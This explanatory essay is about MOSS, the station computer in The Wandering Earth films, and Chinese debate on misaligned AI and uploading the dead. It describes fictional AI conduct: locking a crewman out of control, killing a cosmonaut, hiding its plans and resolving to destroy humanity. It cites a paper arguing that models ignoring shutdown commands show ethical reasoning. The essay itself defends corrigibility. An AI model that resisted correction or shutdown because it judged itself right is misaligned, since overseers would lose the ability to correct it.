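# MOSS in The Wandering Earth and Chinese debate about misaligned AI

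## What MOSS does in the two films

MOSS is the computer that runs the Navigator, a space station in *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a Chinese science fiction film directed by Guo Fan (credited in English as Frant Gwo). In the film, an expanding Sun threatens to swallow the Earth, and the United Earth Government has built 10,000 giant engines to push the planet out of the solar system and towards another star. The station travels with the Earth and warns it of trouble ahead. The prequel, *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), is set in the decades before the first film and shows how people came to build MOSS, which is known there by its model number, 550W.

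Both films opened on Chinese New Year's Day. The first took about $700 million, nearly all of it in China, and after two weeks RADII's *The Wandering Earth* (2019) ranked it second among Chinese films of all time. The second took about $615 million. MOSS's story is unfinished, as a third film is due in two parts, the first on 6 February 2027.

MOSS does not appear in the films' source, Liu Cixin's 2000 novella *The Wandering Earth*. The novella has no thinking computer and no runaway station. Its Earth also gets past Jupiter without technical trouble, as Mitchell van Vuren notes in *Wondering about the Futures of the Wandering Earth* (2020), a comparison of story and film. Guo built his plot out of about five paragraphs of the original. MOSS's plan in the first film reopens a quarrel among the novella's characters over whether to move the whole planet or leave it behind in starships. Guo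 also gave MOSS a kind of calculation that people make in the novella, where rescuers take the young first when magma threatens the narrator's underground city, because the young are more useful to the project, and his mother dies.

In AI research, *alignment* means making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. A system's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. MOSS has at least two candidates, the crew on board and the government on Earth. *Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let people correct it, overrule it or shut it down. It matters most when the people in charge can't be sure the system has the right aims, because it lets them step in after a mistake.

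### The first film: the station leaves

In 2075, Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut, is about to go home after seventeen years on the station. The Earth is approaching Jupiter, whose gravity should fling it onwards. Instead, a sudden spike in Jupiter's pull sets off earthquakes, many of the engines fail, and the Earth is on course to hit Jupiter. On the ground, Liu's son, Liu Qi, ends up in one of the rescue teams racing to restart the engines.

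On the station, the crew goes into hibernation. Liu breaks out of his pod and discovers that the Navigator is leaving. MOSS is abandoning the Earth and turning the station into an ark that will carry the makings of a new biosphere to another planet.

MOSS wakes a Russian cosmonaut, Makarov, to stop Liu, but Makarov joins Liu instead. The two men go outside to reach the control room, and the station's automated defences kill Makarov. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, he uses his last effort to push Liu towards the control room. Liu gets in and tries to override the evacuation, but his authorization is revoked and the station keeps going. The teams on Earth have most of the engines running again, but the thrust is still too weak to turn the planet away. MOSS broadcasts a final message to the world. It also gives Liu instructions, which he refuses to follow.

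Plot summaries often attribute the decision to use the station as an ark to MOSS. Van Vuren, however, writes that the United Earth Government itself activated the Helios Project once the collision looked unavoidable, launching the station as an ark loaded with samples of animal and human life. Reviewers tend to attribute MOSS's behavior to its programming. In Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth (2019)*, the computer "has been programmed to stop" the two astronauts. Another review, *THE WANDERING EARTH (2019, Director Frant Gwo)*, describes it as programmed to preserve the station above everything else, including the Earth.

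A more elaborate version circulates among fans. In the timeline in *Template:电影流浪地球TOP*, on the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, the United Nations secretly adopts an ark plan in 2043 under cover of building a navigation station. The scientists behind the plan had argued that an AI should hold actual control on board. This backstory would explain a lot, but its origin is uncertain, and it fits badly with the second film, where the station's computer is the latest in a line of general-purpose machines. Van Vuren's account is more reliable because it describes the film itself and identifies both the order and the body that gave it.

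The last act centres on Liu Qi's plan to free the Earth from Jupiter, which is pulling away its atmosphere. The Earth's oxygen is mixing with Jupiter's hydrogen, and the shock wave from igniting the mixture might knock the Earth clear. An engineer reconfigures the engine at Sulawesi, in Indonesia, to fire a much taller jet of plasma, but the team has too few people to start it. Liu Peiqiang persuades the government to open its channels for a call for help. MOSS doubts the plan, but rescue crews turn round and come anyway, and get several engines firing.

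The plasma jet falls short, so MOSS had reason to doubt at least the plan as it stood. Liu switches off the fire-extinguishing system in the control cabin and, according to TV Tropes, sets the computer alight with a bottle of vodka. He then flies the station, the Navigator, into the jet to close the gap. The explosion saves the Earth, but it kills Liu and destroys the ark that MOSS was trying to get away.

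One of MOSS's lines stayed in use after the film left cinemas. RADII gives it in English as "Never raise your hopes when asking humans to be rational," and says only that it comes "at a crucial point". By "rational", MOSS means choosing whatever option is calculated to score best against a fixed objective. By that standard, Liu acts irrationally when he risks the only certain survivors on a plan that is unlikely to work. Viewers applied the line to more trivial matters. Within two weeks of the premiere, RADII was using it to describe rival groups of film fans who had fought over the film's rating on the review site Douban and then given the Douban app itself one star.

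MOSS reminded foreign reviewers of HAL, the ship's computer that kills its crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Chinese Film 'The Wandering Earth' Imagines a Journey to a New Sun* calls MOSS "a HAL-like sentient computer". The likeness is almost certainly deliberate, since Guo has said he admires *2001* and MOSS also appears on screen as a red camera eye. If there had been only one film, MOSS might have remained a Chinese version of HAL with a better justification for its actions.

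### The second film: from 550A to 550W

The second film opens in 2044, when the engines are still unproven and much of the public opposes them. A rival scheme, the Digital Life Project, would have people survive as uploaded minds. The government has banned the project, whose supporters attack the space elevator that supplies the work on the Moon.

The 550 machines first appear as equipment for testing the lunar engines. On the Moon, the engineer Tu Hengyu receives a 550C, a quantum computer intended for the test, but a solar storm soon damages it. He offers his own older 550A in its place. The 550A holds a two-minute sample of his dead daughter's mind, which is why he cares so much about what later models can do. The test succeeds, the world comes to support the engines, and the number of 550 machines grows.

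The film covers the spread of these computers in a few seconds of news bulletin, so it is easy to miss. *The Ignition of Species Being*, an essay that interprets the second film through Marx, transcribes the English subtitles. An announcer reports that automation has replaced a great many industrial workers and that over fourteen years the 550 series has built 5,321 engines by "self-decision-making and automated construction". That is more than half of the planned engines. At this stage, governments have handed over the work and Europe has handed over authority to build more of the computers, without any machine seizing control. The Chinese ambassador, Zhou Zhezhi, remarks with a sigh that "sooner or later, we will be replaced by these things."

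550W is the newest and most powerful computer in its line, built mainly to run the Navigator. Its first long scene is a job interview with Liu Peiqiang, years younger here, who wants a post on the station because it might win places in the underground cities for his small son and for his wife, who has cancer. 550W presses him on that motive until he loses his temper. The provocation is a deliberate stress test, designed differently for each candidate. 550W isn't disobeying anyone, but the scene shows that by 2058 it can identify what will make a particular person lose control, and that people have put it in charge of deciding who gets on board.

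Tu then breaks in and uploads his daughter into 550W. The lunar engines explode, and the Moon starts to fall. The film doesn't make clear how the two events are linked, and *The Ignition of Species Being* says only that the upload "somehow" begins the crisis. The government decides to blow the Moon apart with the world's nuclear weapons, but must first crack decades of launch codes. A subtitle reports a connection between 550W and the decryption equipment. The decryption would still take another 714 hours, so 300 astronauts over the age of fifty volunteer to set off the bombs by hand. *The Ignition of Species Being* finds it strange that so capable a machine contributes so little. A suspicious viewer can conclude that 550W was holding back, though no scene shows this.

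At another point Liu asks the computer whether mankind will survive. In the subtitles, it answers that "the fates of civilizations have always been dictated by the choices men make." On a first viewing this sounds modest, even kind.

### The mid-credits scene

The computer sounds different after the credits begin, when it speaks to the copy of his mind that Tu uploaded before he drowned. It now calls itself MOSS. It chose the name, which is "550W" turned upside down, as China Daily explains in *《流浪地球2》里的MOSS,被复旦大学做出来了* (2023), a report on a Fudan University chatbot that borrowed the name.

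MOSS tells Tu's copy that it had a part in all the great crises of the story, including some that have not happened yet. Peliplat's *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, a viewer's review, quotes MOSS's reason and conclusion in English. The reason is "to overcome your obsession with history, the present, and the future", and the conclusion is "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you." This translation is unofficial and has a gap between the two sentences, so the exact wording should be read with caution, but plot summaries agree that "you" means humanity. MOSS keeps a goal its makers would recognize, the survival of civilization, but excludes people from it. It does not say that it hates people or wants their planet. The viewer has to infer what a civilization without living people would consist of, and uploaded minds are the obvious candidate.

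This is one character's claim, and the film does not show MOSS doing most of what it claims to have done. The claim is odd for the 2044 attack, since 550W did not exist yet. Either its predecessors were already acting for it, or MOSS has some unusual relation to time. Peliplat seems to take the first view, since it blames the 550 series as a whole. The film hints at the second. Messages from the future arrive before the crises, MOSS speaks of later events as settled, and a glimpse ahead shows Zhou as an old man during an uprising against MOSS.

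Viewers have built on these hints. A week after the release, a Global Times article on the real technology behind the film, *《流浪地球2》,这些科技离我们不远* (Zhao, 2023), called MOSS the "hidden hand" that fans suspected, but did not confirm their suspicion. Much of the case rests on camera work. Peliplat points out that the film begins and ends on the same red dot in the middle of a lens, so that someone appears to be watching throughout. *The Ignition of Species Being* cites the captions, which announce each disaster in advance and count down to a solar flash 34 years off, and argues that only MOSS could know these things.

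The essay then argues that MOSS has learned that people cooperate only against an outside threat, so it manufactures threats to keep them from destroying one another. This reading is clever, and it suits two films in which every disaster ends with the nations working together. But it is an inference about what MOSS wants, and it is hard to reconcile with what MOSS says it wants. If MOSS stages emergencies to preserve humanity, it has no obvious reason to announce that humanity should cease to exist. *The Ignition of Species Being* goes further and suggests that the first crisis, the dying Sun, may have been a ruse as well, but concedes that "perhaps we'll never really know."

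## Did MOSS disobey? Three readings of its conduct

Viewers who agree on everything that happens in the two films can still disagree about whether MOSS did anything wrong. Some see MOSS as a rebel that turned on its crew. Others think it followed its orders and blame the government that wrote them. A third, more elaborate theory is that MOSS secretly protects people by frightening them into working together. Each reading fits some scenes well, but its supporters have to explain others away.

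### MOSS as a rebel

Petrus Liu, of Boston University, takes the rebel view in his introduction to *The Wandering Earth: Gender, Sexuality, and Geopolitics* (2020), a collection of academic essays on the first film. His plot summary calls MOSS "a rogue artificial intelligence system with its own secret agenda." A film guide from Ohio State University tells students that MOSS "must be eliminated for the earth to be saved," and a commentary on military command systems asks in its title, *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*

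The best evidence for this reading is how MOSS treats the crew. It keeps them asleep while the station leaves, though it could have told them about a legitimate order, and the station's defences kill Makarov once he sides with Liu. Whatever its deeper motives, MOSS denies the crew a say in something they would object to and leaves them no way to appeal.

Guo Fan's admiration for *2001* also supports reading MOSS as a rebel, and in China Film Insider's *CFI Interview* he names *Terminator 2*, in which machines also turn on people, as another favourite. But the hero of *Terminator 2* is an obedient machine, so Guo's taste in films is weak evidence for this reading.

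The word "secret" is the weak point in Petrus Liu's summary, because MOSS could hide a plan from the crew without hiding it from the government.

### MOSS as a servant

The servant reading rests on van Vuren's account, in which the government ordered the ark's launch. If that is right, MOSS is carrying out a contingency plan and has no agenda of its own. Laura Trajber Waisbich, writing in the collection that Petrus Liu introduces, gives this reading some support. She says the rescue teams kept fighting "even when the UEG had admitted defeat," and describes a government that is "either broken or just unwilling to act." A government that had given up on the Earth would badly want its ark to get away, so MOSS would be failing at its job if it let two astronauts stop the ark.

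On this reading, the scenes that look like mutiny are routine enforcement. When MOSS revokes Liu's authorization, it is telling him, correctly, that a crewman can't overrule the government. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that when the government softens, Liu's call for help goes out despite MOSS's doubts. If MOSS were a rebel that had just broadcast its own final message to the world, it would have had every reason to block his.

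Makarov's death is harder to excuse. Either the government approved lethal force against its own astronauts, or it gave MOSS an instruction that didn't mention them. AI researchers call the second mistake a misspecified objective. The written goal omits something its writers cared about, and the system sacrifices that thing whenever this helps achieve the goal. "Preserve the station" contains no exception for a cosmonaut on the outside of the hull. A MOSS with that objective would obey completely and still endanger anyone nearby, and the people who wrote the objective would be mostly to blame.

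The second film's mid-credits scene seriously weakens this reading. MOSS claims a part in every great crisis, past and future, which would include the Jupiter emergency, the government's reason for launching the ark. If the claim is true, MOSS arranged the conditions that led to its order, and following that order to the letter doesn't show that it served the government faithfully.

A defender of the servant reading can either refuse to believe MOSS or adopt a weaker position. On the weaker position, MOSS still serves the goal people gave it, the continuation of human civilization, but has found a solution that its makers would never have accepted. The fault then lies partly with whoever wrote the goal, but MOSS can no longer be defended as following orders, because no official ordered the destruction of humanity.

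### MOSS as a guardian

The guardian reading comes from the Marxist essay on the second film. The essay borrows its premise from the theorist Eric Gans, who holds that the way people treat one another threatens human survival more than the outside world does. On that premise, a quiet voyage of 2,500 years would be more dangerous than a disastrous one, so MOSS causes disasters.

MOSS also has to hide what it is doing, because people in these films readily give up their lives for one another but would be much less willing to do so for a computer. On this reading, the 300 astronauts who volunteer to die on the Moon are dying for MOSS without ever knowing it. The essay compares the arrangement to religion, in which people hand authority to something above them in the hope that it will settle their quarrels.

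The second film's politics support this theory better than the camera angles that fans like to study. After the attack of 2044, the American ambassador reports that 91 per cent of Americans don't believe in the engine project and that the Senate is discussing withdrawal. Fourteen years later the Moon begins to fall, and after one speech every nuclear power hands over its arsenal. The film also includes a joke about the usefulness of a threat. When the young Liu asks his instructor whether the solar crisis is real, the instructor replies, in the English subtitles, "There must be one. Otherwise, what's all this fighting for?"

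The same attack is also the theory's biggest problem. If MOSS or its predecessors staged it to bring the nations together, the plan failed badly, because many countries pulled out and left China to finish the engines. Support returned only after the engines passed their tests, which doesn't fit the idea that crises unite the nations.

Defenders of the theory must also reconcile it with MOSS's wish to destroy humanity. They can treat the crises as a test that people were bound to fail eventually, or say that MOSS guards civilization rather than the people in it. Either change removes most of the theory's appeal. A viewer can accept, as Peliplat does, that the 550 series created all the crises without accepting that it meant well.

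### What Guo Fan has said

*郭帆称未来只拍科幻片* (Shi Wenjing, 2023), a newspaper report on the second film's promotional tour, describes an audience member asking Guo whether MOSS planned Tu Hengyu's car crash. Guo avoided the question, replying that 5,000 crashes had happened around the world at the same moment and that this was a set-up for the third film. He added that Tu had broken no traffic rules and that a truck had hit him.

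That is neither a yes nor a no, though 5,000 simultaneous crashes suggest a common cause, and MOSS is the obvious suspect. The answer fits the guardian reading rather poorly, because deaths on 5,000 separate roads that nobody connects give the nations nothing to unite against. The deaths would make more sense if MOSS wanted something from the individual victims, and Tu's loss did lead him to upload his daughter into 550W.

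Guo also told audiences on the tour that the novella's quarrel between the Earth and ship factions had become a fight between the real and the virtual. This makes MOSS seem less like a broken machine and more like a defender of one side, though it's unclear from this whether Guo thinks that side is evil.

Liu Cixin wrote the novella and produced both films, but he is a less useful source on MOSS than those roles might suggest. According to RADII's *Liu Cixin Reviews New Film Adaption of His ‘The Wandering Earth’*, he called the second film "completely an original work by the film's creators."

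Whether MOSS disobeyed may not be settled yet. Guo said he was still rewriting the third film's script after two and a half years because Chinese technology was advancing too quickly (Jiang, *‘Wandering Earth 3’ script keeps being revised amid China’s rapid tech progress*, 2026). Script adviser Wang Hongwei says the team is developing what it wants to convey about the future of AI alongside the industry itself (中国电影报道, *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展*, 2026). In late November, Guo was reported to be mostly editing, with some shooting still to do (生活帮, *郭帆称流浪地球3还没剪完*, 2026). AI systems that didn't exist when Guo made the mid-credits scene may therefore have a considerable influence on the third film's MOSS.

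### Whose orders, and whose survival

Much of the disagreement between the rebel and servant readings is about whether MOSS's principal is the crew, in which case MOSS mutinied, or the government, in which case Liu did.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A system can be one without the other when the humans involved want different things. On the servant reading, MOSS is aligned with the government but unsafe for Makarov.

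The people on Earth have a claim as well, since the government acts in their name. Nobody asks them about the ark, but the rescue crews who turn round and drive to Sulawesi make their preference fairly clear. By then the government has moved some way towards them by passing on a call for help, though that is much less than agreeing to burn the ark. Until Liu set the station on fire, a loyal MOSS could still have believed that its duty was to protect it.

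Even with one undisputed principal, MOSS would need to know what "preserving civilization" means if nearly everyone dies. The first film's ark might let people live again on another planet, while the mid-credits scene suggests a civilization with no living people. Liu Cixin has some sympathy for a similar idea. *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said of a future shaped by AI that it "may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful." He wasn't talking about MOSS, but someone who agrees with him will find it easier to accept the loss of the Earth than someone who thinks civilization is just the people now living in it.

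### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation can separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. The numbers are invented and do not come from the films.

Let a saved Earth be worth 1 and the loss of everything be worth 0. The ark succeeds with probability *q*, and if it succeeds the result is worth *a*. Liu can gamble the station, which saves the Earth with probability *p* and leaves nothing if it fails. Or MOSS can keep the station, in which case the Earth is certainly lost. The gamble has an expected value of *p* and keeping the station has an expected value of *q* × *a*, so the gamble is better when

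*p* > *qa*.

Suppose the ark has an even chance of succeeding, so *q* = 0.5. Someone who thinks a new colony grown from samples is a poor substitute for the Earth might set *a* at 0.1. The threshold is then 5 per cent, and the gamble is worth taking if its chance of success is higher than that. Someone who thinks the colony would be nearly as good as the Earth might set *a* at 0.9, which raises the threshold to 45 per cent.

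If Liu and MOSS agree that the gamble has a 20 per cent chance of success, Liu should fly into the jet if he puts *a* at 0.1, and MOSS should stop him if it puts *a* at 0.9. They disagree about what the ark is worth, not about the facts or the arithmetic, so a better computer wouldn't settle the dispute.

Liu and MOSS could also agree on *a* but disagree about the odds. If both set *a* at 0.5, the threshold is 25 per cent. If Liu then puts the chance of success at 40 per cent and MOSS puts it at 10, they disagree about physics, and better measurements could show which of them is closer. The same is true of a disagreement about *q*, the ark's chances. If *p* is zero, the gamble cannot succeed, so refusing is right for any positive *q* and *a*, even for a person who cares very little for the ark.

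MOSS was right to doubt the plan to ignite Jupiter's atmosphere from the ground. Flying the station into the jet was Liu's idea, and it had a different probability of success. A computer whose job is to preserve the station is unlikely to search for plans that destroy it, so MOSS's calculations could have been sound and still have left out the best option.

The formula has no term for who gets to decide, so Liu and MOSS could agree on every number in it and still fight over the controls.

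### Being right and refusing correction

Suppose MOSS was right that the gamble was hopeless, that the ark was precious and that Liu was about to throw it away. Was MOSS entitled to lock him out?

*Moral Responsibility or Obedience* discusses recent safety tests in which some language models appeared to disobey shutdown commands. The paper argues that obedience is an inadequate stand-in for ethical behaviour, and that such cases are early signs of ethical reasoning rather than misalignment. MOSS could use the same defence, because a man whose son was on Earth was threatening the only survivors anyone could count on, and MOSS was protecting them.

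Liu cannot tell from MOSS's conduct whether its estimate is sound, because MOSS would revoke the same authorization and give him the same explanation either way. Corrigibility is meant for this situation, because a system that accepts correction only when it agrees offers no protection when it is confident but wrong.

This protection can involve a large expected loss. In the illustration, if *q* is 0.5, *a* is 0.9 and the gamble has a 1 per cent chance of success, a MOSS that gives way to Liu loses 0.44 of expected value, almost half the worth of the Earth. For most machines most of the time, giving way to a mistaken human loses far less, and people can try again afterwards. MOSS is a hard case because people would not get another try. Anyone who thinks it should still have yielded has to accept that expected loss, and hesitation is understandable.

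The mid-credits scene is a good reason not to excuse MOSS's conduct on the Navigator just because its calculation was correct. In that scene, MOSS concludes with the same confidence that humanity must be eliminated. People who accepted the excuse would have to find an error in this new calculation before they could object, which would be hard because MOSS is a quantum computer.

On the servant reading, though, MOSS is the wrong party to accuse of refusing correction. A system that answers to the government should lock out a crewman who tries to override the government, just as a bank's computer should lock out a clerk who tries to empty the vault. MOSS can't be corrigible to everybody at once, so whether it resisted correction on the Navigator depends on who had the right to correct it.

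### The humans were always going to win

The arguments above treat the first film as a case study, but its writers decided that Liu's gamble would work. A real gamble with a 5 per cent chance of success fails nineteen times out of twenty. This one had to succeed for a Chinese New Year film to end properly, so MOSS had to be wrong, or at least too cautious. In *阐释的偏差*, the philosopher Xu Yingjin of Fudan University argues more broadly that the artistic and psychological rules behind AI characters often misrepresent the technology, leaving the public with needless hopes or panic.

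The objection is right about the estimate. Even a real success would prove very little, since one success rules out only a *p* of zero, and a bad bet can still win. The film therefore doesn't show that human hunches beat machine forecasts.

The other disputes don't depend on the ending. If the station had missed, Liu had died for nothing and the ark had been lost, MOSS would still have put the crew to sleep without asking them, and Makarov would still be dead. It would be no clearer whether the ark was worth 0.1 or 0.9, or who had the authority to risk it. The happy ending does change the audience's sympathy, because viewers can easily think little of the ark when the film never shows a world where it was all that was left.

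## Digital Yaya and the uploading of human minds

In the second film, the argument over what counts as human survival is mostly about Yaya, the daughter of the engineer Tu Hengyu. She died in a car crash at five, and her father keeps a recording of her mind on a computer. If that recording is a person, uploading minds is another way to save people from the Sun, besides moving the Earth.

### From the ban to the Beijing server

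Tu recorded Yaya while working on the Digital Life Project, and his mentor Ma Zhao, who led the project, took responsibility. The United Earth Government then banned it. In 2044, the project's supporters destroyed the space elevator at Libreville in Gabon, along with the government's base and the station that supplied the work on the Moon. The attack helped their cause at first, because interest in digital life revived as many countries left the engine programme.

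By then Tu was working on the lunar engines. His own computer, the 550A, could run Yaya for only two minutes before it had to restart her. He asked to use the newer 550C, but Ma refused. When the engine test came to depend on his 550A, he asked Ma for a part in developing later models in return. He hoped one of them could give Yaya "a complete life".

550W is powerful enough to do that. In 2058, Liu Peiqiang's outburst about his family during his interview prompts Tu to return to his daughter's recording, and he uploads her to 550W. The lunar engines explode, and the authorities arrest Tu.

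They soon need him again, because the network that should control the Earth's engines is unfinished, and the engines have to push the planet clear of debris while nuclear weapons break up the Moon. The government decides to use the old internet, which means restarting its root servers in Tokyo, Beijing and Dulles, near Washington. Ma uses the copy of Yaya as leverage to persuade Tu to help. Lunar debris then floods the Beijing data centre, and Ma drowns. Just before Tu drowns too, he uploads a recording of his mind to 550W's network. The government believes the Beijing team has failed, but Tu's copy finds Yaya there, and together they restart the server in time for all the engines to fire.

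### Is digital Yaya a person?

Part of Tu's case is that no one else gets to decide what Yaya is. According to Windows on Worlds' review of *The Wandering Earth II*, he tells Ma that Ma has no right to define what is "real". This is more a challenge than an argument, but it is a fair one, because it's hard to say what test Yaya fails apart from having a body. Ma's own conduct is also awkward for his position, since he can use Yaya as leverage only because Tu thinks she is someone.

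Tu's urgency makes sense if the digital Yaya is conscious, because living on the 550A, where her life stops and restarts every two minutes, would be dreadful. If she is not conscious, he has broken into the world's most important computer for the sake of a recording.

Tu also conflates the claim that the stored Yaya is a person with the claim that she is the same person who died. She could have thoughts and feelings of her own and still not be the girl in the car. The film's best evidence on this point is the mid-credits scene, in which MOSS has made several copies of Tu's own uploaded mind. Each copy presumably remembers being Tu, but they are separate, so they can't all be the man who drowned, and none has a better claim to be him than the rest. Uploading therefore seems to have created new versions of Tu without saving the original. If the same is true of Yaya, her father can give a complete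 life to a new person but not to the daughter he lost.

He might answer that he doesn't care, as long as someone with her memories and her ways goes on living. A grieving father could reasonably accept that. It is harder to offer the same to billions of living people, who would presumably want to know whether they would wake up inside the computer or just be replaced by someone who thinks they did.

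The clearest account of the government's reasons for the ban is *Wandering Earth II* (2023), a commentary by Marina Yue Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. She describes an assembly choosing between moving the Earth, which China favours, and connecting human brains to AI networks, which the Americans favour. She takes the result to mean that for Liu Cixin "civilisation without humanity doesn't exist." The credit probably shouldn't go to Liu, since the film-makers came up with the story, but the principle fits the film's government. On that view, the ban doesn't depend on whether Yaya can think, because the government did not set out to save a computer full of minds.

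There are also practical arguments against digital life. The engines need decades of work from many nations, and digital life gives each an excuse to stop, as several did after the 2044 attack. Uploaded people would also need computers to live in, and the Sun would swallow those too unless somebody moved them. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because computers are much lighter than a planet.

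According to Windows on Worlds, most of the public in the film support digital life. The government has outlawed the method of survival they prefer and is saving people by one that many of them don't want. LSE's *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview* (2024), a report on a panel discussion at the British Film Institute, introduces the digital life project as a possible answer to extinction.

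Reviewers have mostly been critical of digital Yaya. Windows on Worlds calls her an "AI simulacrum", and *The Wandering Earth II takes audiences to a glaring dystopia*, a review in the student newspaper The Epic, says Tu's story shows the danger of a "superficial simulacrum of organic life." The critic at Sarah G. Vincent Views makes a better argument by comparing Tu with Liu Peiqiang, who falls in love, marries and has a son. She thinks the romance is meant to show that "real life has more potential than digital to forge new connections" and to create new life, despite the pain.

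That is true of Yaya on the 550A, where two minutes leave little time for anything new, but less true of the ending. On 550W, she meets a father who is himself a copy and helps him restart a server, which a replay of old memories could not do. This doesn't prove that she feels anything, but "superficial" seems too strong.

Hong Changhui and Ruan Shiwen (2025) make the most careful argument against Tu in *人工智能“复活”技术*, an article about existing Chinese services that use AI to "revive" the dead. They conclude that the recreated people are not subjects with minds of their own. They say that even one who had every memory and spoke fluently would only be producing replies that other people accept. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer written questions so well that people outside assume he understands.

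How strongly this objection applies to Yaya depends on how Tu made her, and descriptions differ. Zhang says Tu spent decades training an AI model on his daughter's memories, which would make the digital Yaya a more advanced version of the products that Hong and Ruan criticise. Plot summaries usually say that he recorded his daughter's consciousness. If that means copying whatever in her brain produced her thoughts, it is less obvious that the digital Yaya only imitates those thoughts. Searle, however, meant his argument to cover any computer program, including one that simulates a brain.

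A review in the state-run Global Times from the film's release, *'The Wandering Earth II' is rooted in Chinese culture*, presents Tu's upload of his daughter's "personality" as love for family, alongside Liu's memories of his wife and son. The reviewer doesn't treat the upload as a crime or a risk, though Tu was breaking the law and the Moon began to fall immediately afterwards.

### What Yaya changes in 550W

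One common reading is that uploading Yaya makes 550W sentient, and some plot summaries say this happened because it analysed her. Before the upload, 550W interviews astronauts and does its work. Afterwards it has chosen a name for itself and plans to destroy humanity. On this reading, Tu's attachment to his daughter is the security failure, because it led a trusted engineer to put a human mind into 550W more easily than any enemy could have.

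The order of events in 2058 supports this. MOSS also claims a part in the 2044 attack, which a defender could explain by saying that the 550 series learned from Yaya earlier, while she was on the 550A. The car crash is harder to explain this way. If MOSS caused it, as fans suspect, then something was acting for MOSS before Tu had any reason to keep his daughter on a computer. MOSS would have killed Yaya in order to be woken by her, which is possible only if it can affect the past.

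A viewer writing on Peliplat instead traces the danger to MOSS's reliance on calculation. In this account, people and MOSS have the same purpose but different ideas of what is "optimal", because people also take feelings into account. MOSS calculates that the engines are far less likely to succeed than turning people into digital life, so it has to kill everyone to stop the engine project and save mankind. The film never shows this calculation, but the theory explains how MOSS can talk about continuing human civilization and destroying humanity almost at the same time. Yaya would then matter to MOSS as a working example of an uploaded human, whether or not she taught it to feel.

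If Peliplat is right, MOSS's plan depends on what Yaya is. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the engines have a 30 per cent chance of success and uploading has a 90 per cent chance. Let a living humanity be worth 1 and an uploaded one be worth *a*. Uploading then scores better when

0.9 × *a* > 0.3,

that is, when *a* is more than one third. Someone who thinks digital Yaya is fully a person might put *a* close to 1, and MOSS wins easily. Someone who thinks she is a simulation with nobody inside must put *a* at 0, and then MOSS's rescue is simply extinction, however good its odds. MOSS and Tu are on the same side of this question. They part over consent, since Tu uploaded one child who was already dead and MOSS would be killing people who had not agreed to any of it.

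The more hopeful reading is based on the restart of the Beijing server. The Earth's engines would not all have fired without the server, and two uploaded minds restarted it after living people had failed. The engine project therefore survives because of the uploading technology it suppressed. This is the film's strongest evidence that digital people can be on humanity's side, but the upload itself may have caused the emergency.

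The rescue also took place inside 550W's own network. If MOSS wanted the engines to fail and could not stop Tu and Yaya, they have some power over it and might restrain it again. But MOSS may have let them succeed, either to test people or because it needed the Earth to reach Jupiter for the next crisis. The rescue does not show which explanation is correct.

The mid-credits scene makes restraint look less likely. MOSS can copy Tu any number of times, and it can presumably delete anyone it can copy. The resistance the film shows comes from a living person, the aged Zhou Zhezhi, who declares during the uprising that human courage also transcends time. Digital Tu and Yaya may yet join that fight, but the second film leaves them under MOSS's control.

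### Recreating dead relatives in China

By 2024, Chinese companies were selling simple versions of what Tu wanted. The reporter Li Yineng described the trade in the Xinmin Evening News (2024), a Shanghai paper, on 2 April, just before the Qingming festival, when families visit their ancestors' graves. Li used the film's Digital Life Project to introduce people who are "backing up" their lives, but called the transfer of consciousness too fantastical for now.

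The main example was Yu Hao, whose life-size digital double greets visitors at the reception desk of his company in Hangzhou. His team divides a person into six groups of traits, such as memories and habits of speech, and uses several AI models together to imitate them. Yu keeps a daily journal to further train his double, which he expects to outlive him. One customer asked him to save what he could of the customer's father, who was becoming forgetful and had perhaps less than two years to live.

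The closest real counterpart to Tu is Bao Xiaobo, a musician who used AI to recreate his dead daughter. He appears in the same article, though Li doesn't compare the two men. Yu says that digital copies can help bereaved families if the copies encourage them to accept the death, and that his company takes advice from trauma therapists for this reason. Tu is the sort of customer they would worry about, because he spent at least fourteen years trying to get his daughter a longer session.

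Liu Chunquan, a lawyer quoted in the Xinmin Evening News, says that recreating the dead is acceptable if both the person and the family have authorised it. Yaya would be a difficult case under that rule, because a five-year-old can't meaningfully agree to be copied and the relative who would agree for her is the one who wants the copy. Tu's upload of himself doesn't raise this problem. Liu also wants digital humans to be traceable and identifiable, partly because criminals could use them for fraud.

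Hong and Ruan mention the second film only briefly, listing it with *The Matrix* and *Ready Player One* as fiction that anticipated real technology. Their main complaint is about money. They cite a price list on which 20 yuan buys a short clip of a dead person's face moving and a 5,980-yuan package offers real-time conversation, so how fully the dead come back depends on what the living can pay. Yaya is an extreme case, because hardware limits her to two minutes and only someone with access to 550W could lift that limit.

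The film is not a standard reference in this debate. Two articles on AI resurrection appeared in the January 2026 issue of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, and neither uses it. Huang's *AI 复活的诉求机制、伦理困境与价值指引* (2026) relies on real cases, including Bao's. Wang Zhenhui's *从尸祭到数字祭* (2026), a Confucian treatment of the subject, takes a fictional example from the British series *Black Mirror*, in which a woman orders a robot copy of her dead boyfriend and finds that it can't replace him. That story is closer to what the companies sell than the film's plot, which involves breaking into a quantum computer. Wang is worried about mourners who come to depend on a product.

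## How Chinese writers and researchers have used MOSS

Most documented uses of MOSS in China have fairly little to do with the character itself. A university borrowed the name for a chatbot, and several journalists and commentators mention the character in passing. Two texts, both about machines and orders, seem to depend on MOSS in particular. A rough test is whether the writer's point would still hold if another fictional computer replaced MOSS.

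### Fudan's chatbot

On 20 February 2023, about a month after the second film opened, Fudan University in Shanghai put a chatbot called MOSS online for public testing. According to TechNode, at least ten Chinese companies were working on rivals to ChatGPT, but none had launched one. Fudan's server crashed a day after the launch, and the laboratory moved to an invitation-only waiting list. The team apologised to users and said that MOSS was "still a very immature model" and that an academic laboratory could not match ChatGPT.

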